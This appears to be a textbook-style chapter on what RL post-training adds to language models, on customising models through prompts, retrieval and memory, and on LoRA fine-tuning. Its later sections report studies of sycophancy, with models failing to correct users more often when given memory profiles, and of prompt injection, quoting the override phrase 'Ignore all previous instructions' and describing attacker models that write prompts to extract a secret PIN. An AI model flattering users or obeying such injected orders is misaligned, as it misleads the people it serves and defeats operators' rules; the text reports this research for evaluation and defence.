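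The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fit the hypothesis less well. The pretrained version needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. Its weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so that program was roughly as large as a complete new set of weights. Post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make an existing level of performance easier to reach.

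All these lengths are upper bounds, because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found. Post-training for both model families had also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the saving.

The measure is also limited because it counts the length of a program but not how long it runs. A few kilobytes of code can train a randomly initialised network to play chess by having it play against itself for a long time. The code contains very little information about good chess, and the network couldn't play before training. Producing an ability with a short program therefore doesn't prove that the ability was already in the weights. The test with random weights helps address this problem, because the same methods achieved almost nothing on mathematics without pretraining.

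Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge open-weight releases. If access to a model barely shortens the program needed for a dangerous task, releasing the weights does little to make that task easier.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Post-training is most likely to create abilities during long RL runs, because the model practises a great deal and has few examples to copy. Researchers test whether this happens by comparing how often a model succeeds before and after RL when it can try each problem many times.

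The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, an evaluator who asks once will probably see it fail. But its chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, called pass@64, is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

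In practice, researchers don't know p. They collect n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%, because that shortcut tends to underestimate.

A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 64. Suppose it solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this "pass@k inversion".

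Results at large values of k also need careful interpretation. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, we can be 95% confident that its chance of solving it on any one attempt is below about 0.3%, but not that the chance is zero.

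### Evidence that RL brings out existing solutions

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. On two sets of competition problems, the share of problems that only the RL model solved was between 0 and 1%. The researchers concluded that RL had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the base models could already reach.

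Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for the same pattern in models that already wrote out long reasoning before RL. The study compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which their developers had started. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer before running out of tokens more often.
- **Reliability:** its finished answers are right more often.
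- **Reach:** it solves problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Yang subtracts the cases in which the starting model succeeded and the RL model failed in this way.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. In physics, four of the starting models often ran out of tokens. RL raised their scores by an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other 16 gained an average of 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved. Only about five of those successes held up when resampled or read.

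Allowing only eight attempts favours RL, because the starting models would have solved more problems with more attempts. But these models had already been trained by distillation, so the study measures only what RL added to a reasoning model. Post-training as a whole may have added more.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After RL, it solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong before RL when always choosing its most likely token. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved all 29. Its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

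In their experiments with another small model, much of the measured gain came from putting answers in the required format. RL increased the share of answers in that format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the grader accepted only that format, but much less when format was ignored. The researchers got about the same result without RL by strengthening a few patterns in the starting model's internal activity. Much longer training also improved the model's mathematics. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

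RL may also change only a small share of a model's token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with an RL-trained version's whenever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model always did, was enough to raise its score to 13.2%.

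But 4% is a larger contribution than it sounds. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model chose about 250 tokens per answer, and each choice affected what the base model generated next. The base model may have reached a correct answer only because of those choices.

### Evidence that RL builds new ones

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The network learned rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, if one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They pretrained it only on single steps like these.

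RL then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder strings needed too many steps to fit, so the network had to combine several steps into one, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After RL, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts.

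Training the network to imitate its own successful answers worked faster at first but soon levelled off, because a successful answer can contain invalid steps, which the network also copied. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it can discourage steps that are common in the failures.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, and puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model the individual steps, but it still rarely solved the harder puzzles even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 puzzles at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

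RL can reweight what a model could already produce and still lead to solutions that, in practice, nobody would have seen before. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 2%. It will find the whole solution about once in 300 million attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 60%, the model will find it about 8% of the time.

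In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that RL looks like it only reweights what a model can already do because developers usually do SFT first. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to saved checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could raise the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although some runs this early failed to improve. Pass@32 also rose. When they did SFT first, RL still raised pass@1, but pass@32 fell slightly.

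Tests of agents provide some evidence from more practical work, and they show a real but small gain in tool use from RL. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts at questions that required tools. In the category with the largest gain, the agent trained with RL solved 81% and the base agent 77%. On mathematics problems, which were not in the RL data, each agent solved 84, including three that the other did not.

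### What the model needs before RL

RL can make a rare success common, but the model must succeed at least once, because under GRPO it learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how far this explains the mixed results.

Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. The test problems combined two to four operations. Some models learned only F, some learned both operations separately, and some also saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. The table gives pass@1 on new combinations before and after each model received the same RL training.

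| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models in the second row could do F and G almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. The third, Gemma, did learn. Its training records show that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough for RL to start from, even though Gemma had solved none of the problems in the separate test.

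The task is very simple and the models are small, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large assistant. But the result fits *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which found gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

A teacher model can help when a model produces no correct solutions for RL to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems near or just beyond what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered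 it by 0.5. The combined method therefore extended what the models could solve, but part of the new ability came from the teacher.

### Which claims conflict

Many of the findings on RL are compatible because they concern different tasks. Yue and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics, which pretraining data covers heavily, so base models could already solve many of the problems occasionally. RL on such tasks can mostly make solutions the base model already produces more likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed problems that required combinations absent from pretraining, where RL can build useful new abilities.

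The replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues locates the tokens at which the RL model makes better decisions, but it can't show whether the ability to make those decisions existed before RL.

Researchers disagree about whether SFT causes the loss of variety. Bansal and colleagues say it does, but they measured only up to 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook RL models at hundreds of attempts. Zhang and colleagues also used an RL model without SFT, and its pass@16 on AIME was 40%, compared with 30% for its base model. A lead at 16 or 32 attempts might still disappear at 500. Testing Bansal and colleagues' model with many more attempts would help settle the question.

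Researchers also disagree about whether long RL runs extend a model's abilities. The ProRL paper reported that its method for prolonged RL enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Yang included a later version, ProRL v2, among the 20 released models and found that, at its training limit, the whole gain in physics came from finishing within that limit. Yang tested only physics and mathematics, so ProRL could still have extended the model's abilities elsewhere.

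The answer also depends on what counts as pretraining. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made later RL much more effective on hard problems. A model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from RL. Including SFT-style examples in pretraining data, as Nvidia has done, also shifts some of the credit from post-training to pretraining.

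Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They are good evidence about how RL works, but they can't show how much the far larger RL runs at leading companies contribute to a model's ability.

### Skills that pretraining leaves out

If RL needs occasional successes, a skill that pretraining failed to teach may be hard to add later. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a surprisingly basic example of such a skill. The test gives three people's birth years, then matches each of three more people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing out any intermediate steps.

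Almost every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, even though all of them could repeat a birth year that the text stated directly. The best models, ordinary networks with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text.

This test covers only base models. The claim that such skills are hard to add afterwards rests on Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics could not learn to correct mistakes through fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including simple reasoning examples from early in pretraining.

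*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) seems to point the other way. Models trained with RL on questions about invented worlds got better at combining facts in real questions. The invented worlds contained no useful facts, so the models couldn't have improved by memorising them. The two results conflict less than they appear to if the RL models could write out their steps, because Allen-Zhu's problem becomes two easy ones when a model first works out who shares a birth year with whom.

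RL is a poor way to teach facts, as distinct from skills. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information. A model that doesn't know a clinic's four-digit telephone extension might need thousands of guesses to find it, while one sentence of text could state it. In the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Zitong Yang writes that even training on text is inefficient when there is little of it, and proposes using a model to expand a small collection into many varied documents before training on them.

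### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when its network contains the information needed for the right one. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the results of probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity.

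One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two groups well, as did simple word statistics. The models' own answers did not, and they often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering a measure of sensitivity by 0.34. On this measure, 0 means guessing and negative values mean a reversed ranking.

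Post-training had the opposite effect for statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and their post-trained versions answered much better. Here post-training improved how the models used information they already contained, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

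Post-training changed more than how the network phrases its final answer, though. For the authorship task, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers.

Laubrock trained a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the training with about 2,000 labelled authorship judgements of news texts added. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, they made it rank human and AI texts in the wrong order, even though all their labels were correct.

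## Customising a model with instructions, documents and memory

Extra training such as Laubrock's can have side effects because it changes weights that the model uses for every kind of text. Businesses and individual users usually customise a model more cautiously, by changing the text in its context and leaving the weights unchanged.

### Same weights, different answers

With θ standing for the weights, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

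P(answer | context; θ) = Π P(tokenᵢ | context, earlier answer tokens; θ)

Customisation of this kind keeps θ constant and changes the context. Suppose two patients ask the clinic's assistant, "When can I come in next week?" The clinic's instructions and the two open slots are the same for both, but the software adds different notes about each patient. With invented probabilities for which slot the assistant offers first:

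| Notes in the context | Tuesday 9.30, ground floor | Thursday 17.30, upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers mornings, needs step-free access | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Works until five every day | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the software swapped the two patients' notes by mistake, the answers would swap too, because the weights contain nothing about either of them.

A carefully written prompt can stop working when a developer replaces the model, because θ changes and the same context produces different answers. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* therefore advises customers to review instructions they wrote for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

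### Instructions, examples and documents

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a downstream developer puts before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The clinic's two pages of opening hours and rules are an example. System prompts can also correct a model's habits. On long tasks, Fable 5.2 sometimes stops early and lists what remains to be done, so Anthropic suggests adding a paragraph that asks it to keep going while there is still work to do.

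Instructions don't control all of a model's behaviour. The prompt affects the length and tone of Fable 5.2's replies, but how much the model thinks depends mainly on a separate "effort" setting. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking when effort was set to medium or higher.

Worked examples are useful when a style is hard to describe. The software firm could paste three good replies into the system prompt, and the model would probably copy their brisk tone. GPT-3 used the same ability, called in-context learning, to follow example translations in its prompt.

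Documents supply facts. The firm could put the clinic's entire handbook into every request, but at Fable 5.2's list price, 100,000 tokens of handbook would add 80 cents to each question. Retrieval avoids most of this cost by finding the relevant passages first. In a common design, the software splits the documents into passages and uses a second network to turn each one into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question, q, and scores each passage, d:

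similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "Can I eat before my blood test?" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on fasting becomes (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. If a passage on parking becomes (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the question is 0. The software adds the fasting passage to the context, and the model uses it to write an answer.

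Retrieval can go wrong before the model starts writing. If the instruction "fast for eight hours" is in one passage and the exception for diabetic patients is in the next, the software may retrieve only the first. The model's answer will then be wrong for a diabetic patient, even though it accurately reflects the retrieved text.

### What the services remember

Users can also write standing instructions, such as "keep answers short". ChatGPT calls these custom instructions and applies them across conversations. Memory differs because the service itself selects much of what it keeps. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when that person later asks what to have for lunch.

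The table compares memory in ChatGPT and Claude, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the service stores | Details the user asks it to save, details it selects itself, and a summary that it keeps updating | Separate topics, which it saves during conversations |
| Other personal sources | Past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, through a search that paying users can request |
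| When it looks for more | When personal context seems likely to improve the response | When the user asks about an earlier conversation |
| Sensitive subjects | May appear if the user has shared them | Off by default for subjects such as health, religion and politics |
| How to avoid memory in one chat | Start an unpersonalised temporary chat | Switch memory off before the first message, or use an incognito chat |

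Claude uses retrieval to search past chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Its memory used to be a summary that the service rewrote every 24 hours. Now, if a user mentions that a deadline has changed, Claude can use the new date as early as the next conversation. Anthropic excludes some information from memory, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks Claude to save it.

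Personal notes can affect which information a model finds as well as how it words an answer. For example, ChatGPT may use a stored location or diet when it writes a web search for restaurants.

These settings apply to the companies' own apps. The clinic's software firm has to decide for itself what to store about patients and when to put it into the context.

### Whose instructions come first

The assistant's context may contain conflicting instructions from the model's developer, the software firm, the patient and a retrieved document. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source.

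OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, sets out five levels of authority. Root rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophes, override everything else. System instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by developer instructions from the business and then user instructions. Guidelines come last. One is a preference for avoiding swearing, which a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level.

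Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. The model can get the fasting rule from a document in the clinic's files, but it should not follow an order hidden there.

One example in the Spec has a business set up a mathematics tutor that gives hints and never full solutions. A pupil writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the answer. The tutor should keep giving hints, because the pupil's instruction ranks below the business's. (What OpenAI calls a developer message is what most people would call the business's system prompt.)

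Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. They say Claude should respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. Apart from some hard limits, Claude is meant to weigh its priorities together, so the outcome of an unusual conflict is harder to predict than under a fixed ranking.

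Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write OpenAI's ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, starting with the highest-ranking source. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the clinic forbids medical advice. If a patient asks for a reply in Somali, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If the patient demands to know the dose of a prescription drug, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the demand. If one message asks for the dose in Somali, applying the formula to the whole message would discard the harmless language request too. The model has to separate the two requests and drop only the one that conflicts with the clinic's rule.

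### Training a model to rank instructions

AI judges are a risky source of rewards for this training. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of such judges, found that when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user. On examples of such conflicts taken from an earlier test, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used these judges in RL could teach a model to wrongly rank the user's instructions above the system prompt.

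Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks that a short program could score. A typical task gives the model a PIN with an instruction to keep it secret, and the program checks whether the PIN appears in the reply. As in Nvidia's training against prompt injection, an attacking model writes a message meant to extract the PIN and revises it after seeing how the model in training responds. The final version becomes a training prompt. As the model in training improves, only stronger attacks still succeed.

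A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and counted refusals as failures. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also replaces the judge with code. Its method runs a program for each of two conflicting text-processing instructions and uses the outputs as the preferred and rejected answers.

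The training by Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini much better at resisting users, at some cost to ordinary conversation:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisting human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Business against user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI against business | 86% | 86% |
| Conversations in which its answer beat that of OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |

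When the researchers put a safety policy into the system prompt, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Some of the 16 tests resembled the training tasks, but the gains on human attacks and on other tests suggest that the model learned more than how to guard a PIN.

### How reliably models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), an outside comparison, found wide differences between models. The researchers ran 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions five times each on 32 model configurations. In one kind of scenario, the system prompt forbids a word, such as "example", and the user asks for "a couple of examples". The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security and would benefit if models did badly. But they describe the scoring in detail, and their AI judge agreed with human labels on all 300 responses they checked.

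On average, models followed the system prompt rather than the user 84.6% of the time. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, up from 90.8% for GPT 5.2, and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%. Every scenario contained a conflict, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower.

How often models followed a rule depended heavily on the type of rule. They kept to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. When the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user asked to leave them out, the models included them 68.7% of the time. A clinic that wants every reply to mention its cancellation fee would do better to have ordinary software add the line.

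Models followed rules more often when the wording was firmer. McCauley and colleagues tested 99 scenarios at several levels of strictness, and models followed a plain rule 78.3% of the time. This rose to 93.2% when the rule included an order to ignore attempts to override it, along with other strengthening clauses. When the instructions also prescribed the exact refusal, the rate was 85.0%, but a model then failed if it kept the rule and used the wrong words.

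Models were worse at ignoring instructions hidden in tool results, scoring 69.6% on average. Scores also varied much more, from 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.4% for Qwen 3. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9% but did not help Qwen 3.

In the tests that involved private information, models kept to the system prompt's limits on disclosure 82.0% of the time. When a tool result contained an instruction to reveal details from another support ticket, they resisted 86.8% of the time. These rates are too low to protect medical records. The clinic's software should leave other patients' notes out of the context and give the model no tool that can fetch them, so that no attack can make the model reveal them.

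OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not always follow its rules, because training can lag behind changes to the Spec, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.

### Personal context and flattery

The clinic's assistant is more useful when it has a note about step-free access. But if another note records that a patient is proud of managing without medication, the assistant may be less likely to question a bad decision. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

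*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, each asking 90 on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

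Each model answered without personal context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from the history. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
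| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues gave the models the profile along with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. If so, developers could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction. The Llama result is less reliable because the model produced nonsense with 38% of the real histories, and the researchers had to exclude those histories.

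Unrelated text also increased agreement in some models. Conversations with no information about the user raised Llama's agreement rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, so some of the effect of a real user history may come from the length of the context.

In a second experiment, students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the history, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. People would disagree about whether this is helpful or an echo chamber.

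In a larger but more artificial test, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) wrote 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, with a doubtful or false claim in each message. They counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

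The effect weakened as the profile got further from the message. When 32,000 tokens of science and programming questions separated them, the failure rate was only 2.42 points above the rate with no personal context. The same questions without a profile lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the profile itself still added 3.87 points.

Jain and colleagues found much larger increases, but the two experiments used different models, messages and definitions of failure. Both experiments suggest the effect is avoidable, since GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. Neither measured how much personal context improved the answers, so they can't show whether the benefits of a profile outweigh the flattery.

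### Where the agreement comes from

A profile can only draw out a tendency that the weights already contain. A common explanation for the tendency to flatter is that people reward flattery when they compare answers for post-training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three collections of human preferences. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

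AI judges can add to a model's tendency to agree inappropriately. The researchers asked a Claude model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with RL, using guides for either 20 such values or their opposites. The copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this result, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

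The evidence on uneven treatment is thinner. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and a student's gender or politics, but with 38 participants they could have missed a real difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who welcomed it. Models therefore more often failed to correct the people least likely to look for a second opinion.

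OpenAI's rules allow a model to adjust its tone to a user's history without being asked, but it may change its stance on facts only if the user explicitly requests it. Software could make a similar distinction by giving the model a user's profile when they ask for a restaurant and withholding it when they ask whether they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. Users can already do this themselves by asking for a second opinion in a chat without memory.

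### What context cannot do

Context can supply a fact the model never learned and bring out a skill it has, but it adds few new skills. A glossary of Somali medical terms would help the clinic's assistant with those terms, but it probably wouldn't make up for too little Somali in the pretraining data. The experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggested that what a prompt can bring out depends on pretraining.

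The customisation also stays with the service that supplies the text. The memories ChatGPT stores about a user have no effect in another company's app. Anthropic is testing a way to move memories between Claude and other assistants, but this moves only the text, and another model may respond to it differently. By contrast, an adapter trained for one user stores the customisation in weights.

Text is easier to check than weights. If the clinic's assistant keeps offering one patient early appointments, the firm can read the notes in the context, delete the one about mornings and ask the same question several more times. If the offers change, that note was the cause. The firm can also restore yesterday's system prompt in a minute. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises making such changes in new conversations, because resuming an old one with altered instructions can cause an error.

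Users see less of this customisation than the firm does. They usually can't read the system prompt, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary and the sources listed under an answer are both incomplete. Claude lists everything in its memory by topic, and users can edit or delete each entry.

Deleting a remembered detail can take several steps. In both services, a memory may remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the detail less likely to come up but keeps the original. To remove it fully, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

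Personal context can also end up in a later model's weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered details to improve its models unless the user has turned off the setting that allows this. Deleting a memory would not reverse any training that had already used it.

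## Customising a model by further training

The clinic's software firm can train the model further instead of sending the same instructions and sample replies with every request. This stores habits, such as a brisk tone, in the model's weights or in a small add-on to them, so the firm can use a shorter prompt.

### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight. The firm would run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its 2,000 old booking conversations. Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Training turns each matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of the same size that holds the changes. Each customised version is therefore a separate, complete model.

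Training also takes far more memory than using the model. For every weight, the software has to store the latest suggested adjustment and running averages of earlier ones, often at higher precision than the weight itself. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

### How LoRA works

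Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Their method leaves W₀ fixed and builds the change from two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the firm chooses, and α sets the strength of the add-on. Training adjusts only A and B, so it changes r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 8:

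- **Full fine-tuning:** 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- **LoRA:** 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many

A small example shows how training fewer numbers limits the possible changes. Let W₀ be 3 by 3, with r and α both equal to 1. If B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0, −0.3), the rows of BA are (0.1, 0, −0.3), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, −0.6). Six numbers determine all nine changes, but every row is a multiple of A, so no choice of B and A could raise only the top-left and bottom-right weights. Rank 2 would allow that, and higher ranks allow more complicated changes.

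B starts as all zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly as the original does. After training, the software can add BA to the original weights, and the customised model then runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the original weights.

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic, because the software never computes an update for the large matrix. For an N by N matrix, Thinking Machines counts 3N² multiplications and additions per token in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA. With N at 4,096 and r at 8, LoRA needs 67% as many. Hu and colleagues measured a similar saving on GPT-3, where each chip processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 without. Both results suggest that skipping the large update saves more work than the add-on creates, although He, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds computation to training.

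The saving in memory matters more to a small firm. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. As He and colleagues note, one consumer graphics card can fine-tune a model with about 32 billion parameters if the fixed weights are also compressed.

### Adapters for one customer or one user

The trained pairs of matrices, one pair per layer, make up an adapter, which is small enough to store separately for every customer. Hu and colleagues made a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, which itself took up 350 gigabytes. A hundred customised versions would therefore need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

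If the adapters stay separate from the weights, one server can hold many of them and apply the right one to each request. A clinic and a law firm can then share one copy of the model and get answers in different styles.

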